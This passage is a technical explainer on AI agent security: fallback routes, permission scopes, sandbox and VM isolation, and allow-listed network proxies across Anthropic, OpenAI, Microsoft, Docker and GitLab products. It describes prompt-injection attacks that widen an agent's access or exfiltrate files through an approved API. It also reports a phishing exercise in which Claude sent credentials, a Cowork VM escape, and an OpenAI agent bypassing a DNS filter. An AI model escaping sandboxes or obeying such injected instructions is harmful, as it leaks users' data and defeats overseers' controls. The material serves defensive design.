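4. It pays the invoice again.

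Changing routes makes duplicate actions harder to prevent. Many payment services, for example, let a program attach a unique key to each request so the service can recognise and ignore repeats. If the AI then retries the payment through the website, the new request doesn't carry that key and looks like a separate payment.

The harness can help by reporting failures more precisely. Wang and colleagues' system distinguishes actions that were definitely never delivered from those that may have taken effect. The agent can safely retry an undelivered action. If the action may have taken effect, the agent should check before retrying, for example by looking for the payment in the account's history. A recent payment may not appear there yet, so if the check is inconclusive, the agent should let the user decide whether to retry.

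Screenshots can also be misleading. OpenAI warned on its July help page that the cloud browser's final screenshot was sometimes blank even when the task was complete, and told users to check the result before retrying.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure as a success. Fan and colleagues point out that a find-and-replace tool can report success after replacing nothing. An agent that trusts the report won't fall back when it should. Checking the document would catch this error, just as checking the payment history can catch a lost confirmation.

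Switching routes can also leave the agent with outdated information. An action through the accessibility tree might open a dialog box over a button that the agent saw in an earlier screenshot. Just before clicking, Wang and colleagues' system compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

### Gaining access without a new decision

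A connector call can fail because the function doesn't exist or because the agent lacks permission. If the calendar connector has no tool for reserving rooms, that doesn't show whether the user wants the agent to reserve one. If the server refuses the call because the user granted only read access, the user may have chosen that limit deliberately. An agent that responds to both failures by opening the calendar's website may override that choice.

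Software can often tell these cases apart, because an MCP server's refusal should name the missing scope. The harness could then ask the user for that scope and keep the agent out of the browser until the user answers. The user would then decide on one extra permission instead of unknowingly giving the agent everything the website allows.

An attacker could also try to cause a fallback, for example by writing in a document that the mail connector is out of service and that the agent should use webmail. If the agent can send messages through webmail but not through the connector, this false report would be enough to widen its access.

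In Anthropic's products, falling back to the screen requires a new decision from the user, since Claude asks before using each program. With the browser, the user may have decided long before. Shlok found that ChatGPT Work records which sites the agent may act on and whether it may move files to or from them. Some permissions apply to a single conversation and others to all conversations. A permission for all conversations saves the user from repeated questions, but it can also let the agent fall back to that site during an unrelated task.

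### Refusing, asking or continuing

When a route fails, the agent can stop, ask the user or continue by another route.

OpenAI originally had the cloud browser stop at any login or payment, which was safe but left many tasks unfinished. The rule was also less strict in practice than OpenAI suggested on its help page. About three weeks after the launch, Shlok was able to take over the browser and sign in to Google, and the session carried over to a new task.

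Asking the user keeps more tasks possible. For example, ChatGPT Work may attempt a CAPTCHA, but only with the user's permission. The question has to make clear what would change. "Allow browser access?" doesn't do this, so a better question would be, "The calendar connector can't reserve rooms. May I use the website, where I could also delete events?"

An agent can reasonably switch routes without asking when the new route only reads public information. For example, if a search tool fails, it can look up a restaurant's opening hours on the restaurant's website. It should ask before it uses another account or program, or changes anything by a route the user hasn't approved. If a user or administrator has deliberately withheld a permission, the agent should stop unless that person changes the decision.

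A product could also exclude a whole tier. In the invented example, ruling out screen control would mean 6 fewer completed tasks and 4 fewer failed attempts in every 100. That would be worthwhile if the failures were payments to the wrong person, but not if they were badly formatted slides.

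## Isolation: what a container or virtual machine encloses

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do during a task by putting a boundary around part of its work, whereas excluding a tier limits which tasks the agent can attempt. The protection depends on what enforces the boundary and which of the agent's tools run inside it, and in Cowork most of those tools run outside.

### Four kinds of boundary

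Suppose an agent is turning a folder of invoices into a spreadsheet and runs a malicious conversion script from the internet. The script tries to delete everything in the user's home folder and steal the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to servers.

To open a file or use the network, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox restricts which requests the kernel grants. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Under its default rules, the script could delete the invoices if they were in the project folder, but almost nothing elsewhere. It could read the SSH keys, because the sandbox allows reading outside the project, but it couldn't send them anywhere without network access. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both files and the network. Otherwise the script could send the keys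 to its author over an open network, or use unrestricted access to files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

An operating-system sandbox starts quickly and is easy to set up, but the script inside it still shares a kernel with the user's other programs. A flaw in the kernel could expose the whole computer, and a mistake in the sandbox's rules could expose the user's files.

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of the system, but it ordinarily shares the host's kernel. gVisor hardens the container by adding a second, smaller kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This kernel handles most of the container's requests itself, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. When Claude runs code in a chat on claude.ai, Anthropic uses a gVisor container on its own servers. The script would find only that session's files, which disappear afterwards, and no home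 folder or SSH keys. The extra kernel slows the code somewhat, and the agent can't work directly in the user's folders. If the script escaped, it would threaten Anthropic's servers and perhaps other customers' sessions, but not the user's computer.

A full VM has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs the VM, separates the VM from the host computer. Even if the script gained administrator rights inside the VM, it would control only the VM. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated VM as the strongest separation available to Claude Code users and the option that takes the most effort to set up. A VM also has to start a whole operating system. A flaw in the hypervisor, or in a channel between the VM and the host, could still expose the host.

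Most VMs for agents need such a channel because the agent has to work on the user's files. Docker, the container software company, offers small VMs for agents and warns that a shared folder can carry harm to the host even when no software flaw is involved. In its direct mode, the agent edits the user's real project files, and some of those files run automatically later. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that the version-control program Git runs at certain moments, such as when the user saves a change. The malicious script could add a hook to the project folder, and the user would then run it outside the VM. Git's usual list of changes doesn't show new hooks, so the user might not notice. Docker also has a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the files.

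A cloud desktop is a separate computer, with its own screen and programs, in a provider's data centre. The script couldn't delete anything on the user's machine from there. The customer pays for the second computer, and the agent can't use the user's local files or programs unless someone makes them available there. An escape would threaten the provider's systems. But if the cloud desktop is signed in to a mailbox or connected to a company's file server, the script can do damage there without escaping.

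### Cowork's first design

Anthropic chose a full VM for Cowork because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. A developer can often tell from a command which files it will delete, but most Cowork users can't.

In the first version, the whole agent, including the agent loop, ran inside the VM. Claude worked there as an ordinary Linux user. The VM contained the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings, but nothing else from the user's computer. The malicious script could have damaged the invoices, but it couldn't have found the rest of the home folder.

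Cowork can share a folder in three modes. Read-only suits the invoices, which the agent doesn't need to change. Read-write suits the folder for the finished spreadsheet. The third mode lets the agent write files but not delete them. This protects against accidental deletion, but the agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

Shared folders can also contain symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link in the invoice folder could point to the user's SSH keys. The software must follow the link to its destination before checking whether the agent may open it. If it checks only the link's own path, which is inside the permitted folder, the agent could open the keys. Anthropic also lets business customers restrict which folders their staff can share.

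The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, an encrypted store, and never enter the VM, so the script can't steal them. The VM instead gets a token with reduced rights for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without ending the user's own login. As with the passwords in ChatGPT's cloud browser, keeping a credential secret doesn't always prevent its use. Docker's VMs, for example, can pass requests to a program on the host that signs data with the user's SSH keys, so a script in the VM can get data signed even though it can't copy the keys.

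Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM. Two work outside the VM's kernel, so they should hold even if an attacker takes full control inside the VM. The other four depend on that kernel.

Cowork's first design also had no program that could exempt a command from isolation. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get that program to run a command without it.

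### Why Anthropic moved the agent loop

Cowork originally ran entirely inside the VM, including its agent loop. When the VM failed to start, Cowork didn't work, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the VM.

It also moved local connectors to the host. They were harder to audit inside the VM, and VM updates could break them. Some needed to run on the host anyway because they had to work with other programs there, such as databases.

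According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent loop, file tools, web fetching and local connectors run directly on the user's computer, where the app checks them against the user's folder permissions and the organisation's network settings. Shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the VM. If the VM can't start, the file and web tools still work, but shell commands return the message "workspace unavailable".

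Anthropic says this change had "minimal security impact" because the VM still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

### Testing Anthropic's claim

Willison (2026) often complains that sandbox makers document their products too poorly for anyone to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account as an exception, and it is detailed enough to test his claim.

The claim is strongest for code. A program can attempt anything its environment allows, and the malicious conversion script would still run inside the VM. A file tool is less dangerous because it carries out only fixed operations, such as reading or editing a named file.

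But the file tools did lose a layer of protection. In the first design, files outside the shared folders didn't exist inside the VM, so the agent couldn't open them. Now the file tools run in the desktop app, which can open any file the user can, so it has to check each path itself. A bug in that check, for example in how it handles symbolic links, could let the agent read the SSH keys without escaping from the VM.

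Anthropic reports that the standard hypervisors and kernel filters in its products have been dependable, while software it built around them has failed. Since the redesign, the protection of files outside the shared folders depends partly on this kind of custom software.

Local connectors lost the most isolation when they moved from the VM to the host. A compromised connector could have damaged only the VM and the shared folders before, but now it can do whatever the user can. Administrators can disable local connectors, but staff then lose the functions those connectors provide.

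The VM may also be weaker than Anthropic thought. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that a previously unknown Linux flaw had let Cowork break out of its local VM and reach files on the host Mac, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. This weakens Anthropic's argument that moving the loop was safe because the VM still contains the agent's code. It isn't evidence against the move, though, since that code ran in the VM under both designs.

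"Minimal" therefore seems fair for code but too optimistic for file tools and local connectors. Anthropic supports the claim with an argument rather than test results, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The redesign may still have been the right choice, because someone whose copy of Cowork won't start may turn to a tool with no VM.

### From the user's computer to Anthropic's servers

Remote sessions moved the boundary again, this time to an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. A malicious script that escaped from it would reach Anthropic's systems, not the user's Mac, and couldn't search a home or office network for other devices.

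Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests that few individual subscribers still use the local design. For the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, the only local sessions it describes are tasks that users started on their computers before 6 October. Claude for Government still runs its sandbox on the user's computer.

Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists the functions that still reach the user's computer through the desktop app:

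- local files and folders
- local connectors
- Claude in Chrome
- screen control

The browser built into the desktop app works the same way. If Claude edits the wrong file in a connected folder, the damage is the same whether the agent loop runs in a data centre or on the user's computer. Anthropic says in its guide for new users that isolation protects the computer but doesn't change what Claude can do through the access the user has granted.

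Users can cut that access by closing the desktop app. A remote session then continues but can no longer reach their computer. This is a much firmer limit than asking Claude to stay away from their files. It doesn't affect remote connectors, so Claude could still send an email through one after the user has closed their laptop.

Remote sessions, unlike local ones, also share Claude's memory with the user's chats. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection can do lasting harm if it gets into anything the agent reloads, such as memory or a shared folder. A fresh isolated environment doesn't help if the agent reloads the attacker's instructions into it.

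### What lies inside and outside

The table shows which tools run inside the isolated environment in each of four arrangements. The last is a developer's own VM or container, set up so the agent does all its work inside it.

| | Claude Code with its command sandbox | Cowork, local session | Cowork, remote session | Developer's VM or container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside, on Anthropic's servers | Inside |
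| File tools | Outside | Outside | Outside for files on the user's computer | Inside |
| Web fetching | Outside | Outside | Away from the user's computer | Inside |
| Connectors | Outside | Outside | Outside | Usually outside |
| Browser | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Screen control | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

Tools that run outside a container or virtual machine can still have protections. In a local Cowork session, for example, the app checks file tools against the list of connected folders, though a hypervisor doesn't enforce those checks.

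Cowork's VM therefore contains code that the agent runs alongside the connector, browser and screen tiers, but it doesn't cover the tiers themselves. When the agent falls back from a connector to the browser and then to the screen, the VM doesn't limit any of its clicks.

Claude Code users can sandbox the whole program with Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It puts the file tools, local connectors and hooks under the same rules as shell commands. The command sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended work, so Anthropic recommends the runtime, a container or a VM for anyone who lets Claude work without permission prompts.

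Isolation can differ even between tabs of the same app. According to Anthropic, the Claude for Government desktop app runs Cowork's shell commands in a VM but runs those from its Code tab directly on the user's computer. On macOS and Linux, an operating-system sandbox normally limits the Code tab's commands. Windows has no such sandbox, so the administrator's lists of permitted folders and network addresses don't restrict those commands there.

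### The same click in a container and on a real desktop

Screen control shows most clearly that isolation depends on the set-up, not the tier. Anthropic's working example for developers runs everything inside a container. The container has a virtual display that exists only in memory and a simple Linux desktop with programs such as Firefox and LibreOffice. The harness takes screenshots of this display and sends Claude's clicks to it.

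Suppose Claude means to open a file but clicks "Delete" by mistake. In the container, the click deletes a file the developer put there for the task, and the developer can start again with a fresh container. In Cowork, the same click deletes a file on the user's computer.

A container doesn't protect accounts that the agent can open from inside it. If a developer signs in to a real mailbox in the container's Firefox, a wrong click by the agent can delete real email. Anthropic therefore also advises developers to keep login details and other sensitive data away from the model and to limit which websites it can reach.

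Cowork can't simply copy this arrangement. People use its screen control because they want Claude to work in their own programs, with their own files and logins. An empty Linux desktop would be safer, but Claude couldn't do most of that work there.

### Giving the agent its own account or computer

Microsoft has built two systems meant to let an agent use Windows programs while keeping it off the user's desktop. One gives the agent a second account on the user's PC, and the other gives it a separate PC in the cloud.

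Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a separate account for Copilot Actions, a feature that lets Copilot operate programs and files. Windows gives the agent a standard account without administrator rights and an "agent workspace" with its own desktop. The agent clicks and types there while the user works on the ordinary desktop, so a misplaced click can't land in the user's open chat.

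As of December 2025, this was an experimental feature that an administrator had to switch on. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the agent could use any program installed for all users of the PC and could request access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user could allow access always, never or case by case, but the choice covered all six folders together. Many people keep nearly all their files in these folders, so one approval could expose far more than sharing a single folder with Cowork.

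Microsoft chose a separate session for the agent because it uses fewer resources than a full VM for common tasks. But the agent's session and the user's session share the same Windows kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the user's session. By default, Windows confines registered local connectors to the agent workspace, whereas Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors onto the host.

In the preview, the PC wouldn't sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and a user who tried to shut down the PC might see a warning that someone else was still using it.

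Microsoft's second system, Windows 365 for Agents, uses Cloud PCs, which are Windows desktops in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft says an agent checks out a Cloud PC for a task, then returns it for other agents to use. Administrators manage the machines through the same identity and device-management services as their employees' computers, and can inspect session logs and step in while an agent works. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* reports that the system is in public preview and can automate older software that has no API, which otherwise requires screen control on an employee's desktop.

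A Cloud PC accepts no incoming connections from the internet, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026). The Cloud PC and the user's device both connect outwards to Microsoft's cloud, which links them. This makes it harder for an outsider to attack the Cloud PC directly, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which arrives in the pages and documents the agent opens.

Running a screen-control agent on a Cloud PC isolates it from the employee's laptop, but not necessarily from the company's systems. The agent needs access to those systems to do its job, and if it is misled, it can misuse that access as easily as an agent running on the employee's computer. The advantage of a Cloud PC is that the company can give the agent its own identity with fewer rights than any employee has, whereas an agent on an employee's own desktop starts with access to everything the employee can open.

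### Startup failures and gaps in monitoring

Isolation adds parts that can break. A local Cowork session on Windows can fail because a background service has stopped, or because Windows saves new content to a different drive from the one Cowork expects. In Claude for Government, if an organisation blocks Anthropic's download site, the VM may not start after an app update until the app fetches a new component.

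Some fixes remove more protection than necessary. Claude Code's sandbox can fail to start inside a container-based cloud workspace. Claude for Government administrators can solve this by turning the sandbox off for users of these workspaces. But the setting applies on every device they use, so Claude's commands also run without the sandbox on their laptops.

Isolation also hides the agent from security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. EDR software can't inspect Cowork's local VM, where it might otherwise detect the malicious script searching for keys. As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export records of Cowork's activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. These records help an investigator afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that they don't replace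 live monitoring.

According to Anthropic's overview for administrators, Cowork activity does not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. A company that hasn't set up the OpenTelemetry export before an incident may therefore have no central record of what the agent did.

Claude for Government keeps a fuller log on each user's disk, with prompts, answers, tool results and permission decisions. The app doesn't send this log anywhere, which protects privacy but means an investigator needs access to the computer to read it. The log may also be unreliable after a serious attack, because a malicious local connector runs with the user's rights and could probably alter it.

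One of Microsoft's stated aims in giving agents separate accounts is to let Windows tell an agent's actions from a person's, which makes investigations easier. When Claude uses screen control, it works in the user's own account, so a program's history will normally show Claude's edits as the user's.

### When the sandbox can't start

If a sandbox fails, the product can either refuse to run the agent's code ("failing closed") or run it without protection ("failing open"). Cowork fails closed for shell commands, which stop working until the VM recovers.

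GitLab, a company whose platform hosts and tests software, fails open by default. Its agents carry out jobs called flows on machines called runners, inside a sandbox built with Anthropic's runtime. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes what happens at the start of a flow:

1. The runner looks for the sandbox software.
2. If it finds the software, it tests whether it can create a sandbox. This can fail if the runner lacks the necessary system privileges.
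3. If the test succeeds, the flow runs with limits on files and network access. For example, it can't read SSH keys.
4. If the software is missing or the test fails, the flow runs anyway, and GitLab puts a warning in the job's log.

In the last case, the administrator's network rules don't apply either, so the flow can contact any address the runner can reach. GitLab does this so that work can continue when the sandbox can't start. This is a poor default for an unattended agent, since the flow may have finished before anyone reads the warning.

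Administrators can change the default by selecting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The job then fails with an error, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off.

Claude Code has the same default on a developer's computer. Anthropic says that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless someone has set the option "failIfUnavailable". A warning is more useful here because a developer may be watching, but a company that relies on the sandbox should still set the option.

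The standalone sandbox runtime is stricter. It won't start if its settings file is damaged. If the default file doesn't exist, it starts with no network access and very little write permission, so misplacing the file is inconvenient but safe.

Even GitLab's stricter setting can't guarantee a sandbox. It checks for a command called "srt", but a careless or malicious project that supplies its own container image or set-up script could include a program with that name that does nothing, and still pass. For jobs that run without a sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting network traffic with an outside control, such as a firewall on the machine that hosts the runner. Such a firewall would also help against a fake "srt", because it doesn't depend on which program the project supplies.

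## Allow-listed networking: how it works and what it leaves open

A firewall outside the sandbox can limit where an agent sends data even when the sandbox has failed. In the strictest arrangement, default-deny, a filter blocks every destination except those on an allow-list. A misled agent can still misuse a destination on the list, and in products like Cowork, much of the agent's traffic never passes through the filter.

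### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent is comparing prices for spare parts, and a script in its sandbox needs a page from the supplier's site, parts.example.com. In a default-deny design, the request typically goes through these steps:

1. The script knows the site's name but needs a numerical address to connect. Programs normally look this up in the Domain Name System (DNS). In a strict design, the sandbox can't make lookups itself and leaves them to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic for others.
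2. The script sends the proxy the site's name and a port number, usually 443 for encrypted web traffic.
3. The proxy compares both with the allow-list.
4. If they match, the proxy looks up the address, connects to the supplier's server and passes data in both directions.
5. If they don't match, the proxy refuses the connection and records the attempt.

A clear error helps developers tell a missing allow-list entry from a broken website. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes the filter in Claude Managed Agents, a service that lets developers run agents on Anthropic's servers. When the filter blocks a web request, the sandbox receives an error that names the host.

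The design works only if traffic cannot bypass the proxy. Many programs use a proxy if their settings specify one, but a malicious script can ignore those settings. *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, by a developer at the software consultancy INNOQ, describes a filter for coding agents in a VM. Because scripts can ignore proxy settings, the developer added firewall rules inside the VM that drop most traffic not addressed to the proxy.

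These rules disappeared whenever the VM restarted, so the developer wrote a small service to reload them. If reloading fails, a flashing warning appears but the network stays open. The developer had tried cutting off the network instead, but that made the whole VM unusable. The rules protect the VM only while the agent lacks administrator rights on it, since an administrator could rewrite them.

Enforcing the rules outside the VM avoids this weakness. Docker gives the agent full administrator rights inside its VM but sends permitted traffic through a proxy on the host. In Cowork's cloud sessions, all traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy that code inside can't reconfigure or bypass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

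DNS lookups need a filter too, because they can leak data. The requested name can contain the data, and the lookup may reach a server that an attacker runs. The INNOQ developer initially left DNS open and plans to restrict it for this reason. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a DNS filter on 20 September 2026 and contacted an outside chatbot.

### What the filter can read

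Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the website. A proxy that only forwards this traffic can see the site's name, the port and the amount of data, but not which page the program requests or what it sends. The proxy can therefore distinguish a price lookup on a supplier's site from an upload of the customer database to the same site only by the amount of data.

To read more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It poses as the supplier's site to the script, reads the request, and opens its own encrypted connection to the real site. The script would normally reject the proxy as an impostor, so someone first has to make the programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the proxy uses. The INNOQ developer decided against decryption because it meant changing the list of trusted certificates for every client. Decryption also means that anyone who breaks into the proxy can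 read passwords and documents as they pass through.

In return, the filter can judge individual requests. Every web request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to send data. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that restricts Codex cloud tasks to GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. This blocks most ordinary uploads.

Limiting requests to methods such as GET doesn't block every leak, because the address in a GET request can contain data, as in Google's example of a link that ends with an account number. Some websites also change records in response to a GET request. The restriction can also break legitimate work. Git, for example, uses POST when it downloads a repository over the web.

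### Credentials the agent never holds

A proxy that can read and change requests can also add login details to them. OpenAI offers this in the sandboxes it hosts for developers who build agents with its API. The developer stores the supplier's key in a vault, and the sandbox receives only a placeholder. When the script sends the placeholder to the supplier, the proxy replaces it with the real key. If a prompt injection makes the agent reveal its key, the attacker receives only the placeholder. Docker's proxy similarly overwrites the part of the request that carries the login, according to Docker's *Credentials*.

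OpenAI uses two lists of hosts for this. One determines which hosts the sandbox can contact, and the other which of those hosts may receive the key. An agent may need both a package registry (a public store of software components) and the supplier's site, but it has no reason to send the supplier's key to the registry.

The placeholder works only when the script passes it on unchanged in the header of an encrypted request. Some services require a signature calculated with the key, which a script that has only the placeholder can't produce. For those, OpenAI recommends that the developer's own application hold the key and offer the agent a function that does the signing. After an incident, the developer has to cancel the key with the supplier and stop any running session, because deleting the key from the vault does neither.

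A misled agent can still use a key that it can't read, just as it can use a signed-in browser without knowing the password. The proxy can reduce this risk by limiting what the key may do. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains how Claude Code's cloud sessions handle GitHub:

- The sandbox holds a restricted credential, and a dedicated proxy swaps it for the user's real one.
- Claude can upload changes only to the branch (the line of development) that it is working on.
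- Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories that the user has attached to the session.

A misled agent could still add bad code to its own branch, but it couldn't use the API to alter the user's other repositories. Users lose this protection if they put their own GitHub token in the environment's settings. The sandbox then receives the token unchanged, and anyone who uses the environment can read it.

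### A small rule set

Suppose the price-comparison agent needs Python packages and the supplier's catalogue, and nothing else. In a made-up notation, its rules could be:

```
default            deny
dns from sandbox   deny

allow  pypi.org                port 443  GET, HEAD
allow  files.pythonhosted.org  port 443  GET, HEAD
allow  parts.example.com       port 443  GET, HEAD  add supplier_key
```

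The Python Package Index (PyPI) needs two entries because it publishes its catalogue at one address and its packages at another. The rules use exact names because a wildcard such as \*.pypi.org would also permit the address where developers upload new packages.

Even if an attacker completely misled this agent, its code could do fairly little over the network. It could read whatever the supplier's key gives access to. It could download a malicious package, since the filter checks where a package comes from but not what it contains. It could also put private text into the addresses it requests, but only PyPI's operators and the supplier would receive that text.

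If the agent later has to place orders, the developer could permit POST requests only to the supplier's order page. A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic would enforce only the host names and ports, so the agent could send anything to any of the three hosts.

Some products make such a narrow policy inconvenient to set up. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes accept between 1 and 100 exact host names, with no wildcards. A developer can also list the three hosts in Claude Managed Agents. But to have Anthropic install the Python packages before the agent starts, the developer must permit Anthropic's whole set of package hosts, rather than just listing PyPI's two by hand. That set has 36 entries, including GitHub, GitLab and registries for languages this agent doesn't use.

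### Access levels and defaults

The companies' defaults differ widely, even between products from the same company:

| Product | Network choices | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the cloud | None, Trusted, Full or a custom list | Trusted |
| Claude Managed Agents | Limited or unrestricted | Unrestricted if created through the API, limited if created through Claude Studio |
| Cowork in the cloud | The organisation's setting | No network on Enterprise plans |
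| Docker's local sandboxes | An editable allow-list | Docker's own list |
| Codex in the cloud (May 2026) | Off, or on with a choice of lists | Off |
| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes | Disabled, restricted or enabled | Enabled |
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | Open, or a custom list | Apparently open |

The allow list for Claude Code's "Trusted" level has about 200 entries, most of them for software development. At the "None" level, the sandbox's own network is closed, but GitHub operations, connectors and Claude Code's link to Anthropic's API continue to work. A user who chooses "None" to keep a project private should also remove any connectors the task doesn't need.

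Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* gives the two defaults for Managed Agents. The open network default is surprising, because Anthropic tells developers to use limited networking unless the agent must reach sites they can't list in advance. Shell commands also run without approval by default. A developer who accepts both defaults gets an agent that can send anything in its sandbox almost anywhere without asking.

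The filter seems sound when developers turn it on. The security company Pluto Security reports in *Securing Claude Managed Agents* that all its attempts to get around the filter failed. It also warns that the sandbox may still be able to reach some Anthropic infrastructure that isn't on the developer's list.

OpenAI keeps network access off by default for the agent in Codex's cloud tasks, citing the increased security risk. A set-up script with full internet access runs first, so it can download what the project needs before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. OpenAI leaves network access on by default in its hosted sandboxes, though they can run similar work.

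ChatGPT Work is the most open consumer product in this group. Willison tested its cloud version in August 2026 and found that code it ran could reach the wider internet. Users can restrict access to a list of domains, but he concluded that "the default appears to be open to all". Ordinary ChatGPT chats blocked such access.

Willison called the open network incredibly useful. The agent can download a project from GitHub, install its dependencies, and use it to work with other websites. But he also found that files persist between sessions, and his workspace had accumulated 171 folders. If a prompt injection misled the agent during one task, the agent could read files from all the earlier tasks and use the open network to send them anywhere. An allow-list would reduce the risk of the agent sending files out, but the user has to know the setting exists.

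### Data that left through an approved address

Treating an allow-list as a list of trusted destinations is a common mistake. An attack on Cowork, which an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, shows why.

Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so its allow-list included the API's address. The same API can also be used to upload files to an Anthropic account. The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. Hidden instructions in that file got Claude to upload other files from the folder, using a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allow-list.

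Anthropic says the sandbox had worked perfectly, because nothing escaped from the VM and no traffic went to an unlisted address. The mistake was to assume that data sent to Anthropic would stay with Anthropic and the user. Anyone can open an Anthropic account, so allowing the company's address also allowed uploads to a stranger's account.

Anthropic now treats each allow-list entry as permission to use every function the address offers. A review of each entry should therefore cover what the agent could do there and under whose account, as well as who runs the site.

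The fix was a second proxy inside the VM that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only those that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that VM, and rejects any other key. It also blocks certain headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere for the agent.

Anthropic put this proxy in the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. A request with the attacker's key looks like a normal request from a paying customer. Only the VM can identify the session's token. But malicious code that gains full control of the VM may be able to interfere with the proxy, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it guards against this.

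The fix also covers only one address. The restriction on GitHub repositories in Claude Code's cloud sessions works on a similar principle, but Anthropic describes no such check for most other entries on the Trusted list. Some of those entries are wildcards that permit every address under amazonaws.com or googleapis.com, where Amazon and Google host services for a huge number of customers. These entries limit which company's computers a session can reach, but not which customer's data store on them. Docker's default list has similar wildcards, and Docker advises users to remove those they don't need.

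A company can narrow such access by running its own copy of a package registry and allowing connections only to that copy. Willison (2026) found in January that ChatGPT's sandbox did something similar, blocking general internet access but letting package installers fetch components through OpenAI's internal proxies. By August, these downloads no longer seemed to work in ordinary chats.

### A phishing exercise at Anthropic

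Filters can be imprecise, but they don't depend on the agent recognising an attack. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise on its own staff to test how much this matters.

During an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a participant sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that asked for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee pasted it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the employee's login details for Amazon's cloud services and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the login details 24 times.

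This is compatible with the success rate of about 0.1% for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's benchmark. Those attacks test prompt injection, and the model's defences against it rely on distinguishing the user's wishes from someone else's. Here the user had entered the instructions, so neither the model nor an automatic checker had a mismatch to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

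All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show that this prompt worked dependably, but not how often phishing would succeed in general. A more suspicious model might question any instruction to send credentials elsewhere, whoever gave it. But a developer sometimes has a good reason to move credentials, and the model can't always tell from the request whether there is one.

A network filter blocks any request to a destination that isn't on its list, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a model's mistake. It can do this without determining what the user intended. Anthropic also recommends keeping credential files outside the folders the agent can read. This matters because an attacker may find a way to receive data through a permitted address, as the attack on Cowork showed.

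After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Anthropic's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A filter on the sandbox's network wouldn't have kept those agents from reading it, because connectors can bring in such text by another path.

### Which traffic the filter covers

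An organisation that uses Cowork can set which addresses the agent's code may reach. This setting applies to the sandbox but not to most of Claude's other ways of using the network:

| Traffic | Covered by Cowork's network setting? | Main limit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox | Yes | |
| Web fetch (opening a page by its address) | No, with a possible exception for local sessions | Only search results and addresses the user has shared |
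| Web search | No | The organisation can turn it off |
| Connectors | No | Scopes and approval of individual tools |
| Browser | No | Lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| Screen control | No | Approval of each program |

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* lists the exemptions for web fetch, web search, connectors and the Chrome extension. The other two exemptions follow from where the traffic starts. The built-in browser and the desktop programs that Claude operates through screen control both run on the user's computer, so their traffic doesn't pass through the sandbox's proxy.

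Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether an organisation's network settings apply to web fetch. The architecture overview says that in local sessions the desktop app applies these settings to web fetches. The guidance for Team and Enterprise plans says they don't apply to web fetch, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The two pages may describe different kinds of session. An administrator who relies on the settings should test them by asking Claude to fetch a harmless page from a blocked site.

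Web fetch is less of an exfiltration risk than the exemption suggests, because Claude can't compose its own addresses and may open only those from search results or the user. It can still fetch a malicious page that appears in those results, so the rule protects more against data leaks than against prompt injection.

In May 2026, Anthropic stated that the network setting for Managed Agents didn't affect web search or web fetch. By late November, if the developer chose limited networking, the same list of allowed hosts applied to both tools and the sandbox. A fetch from an unlisted host now returns an error, and a search omits results from unlisted hosts. If the list is empty, neither tool returns any content.

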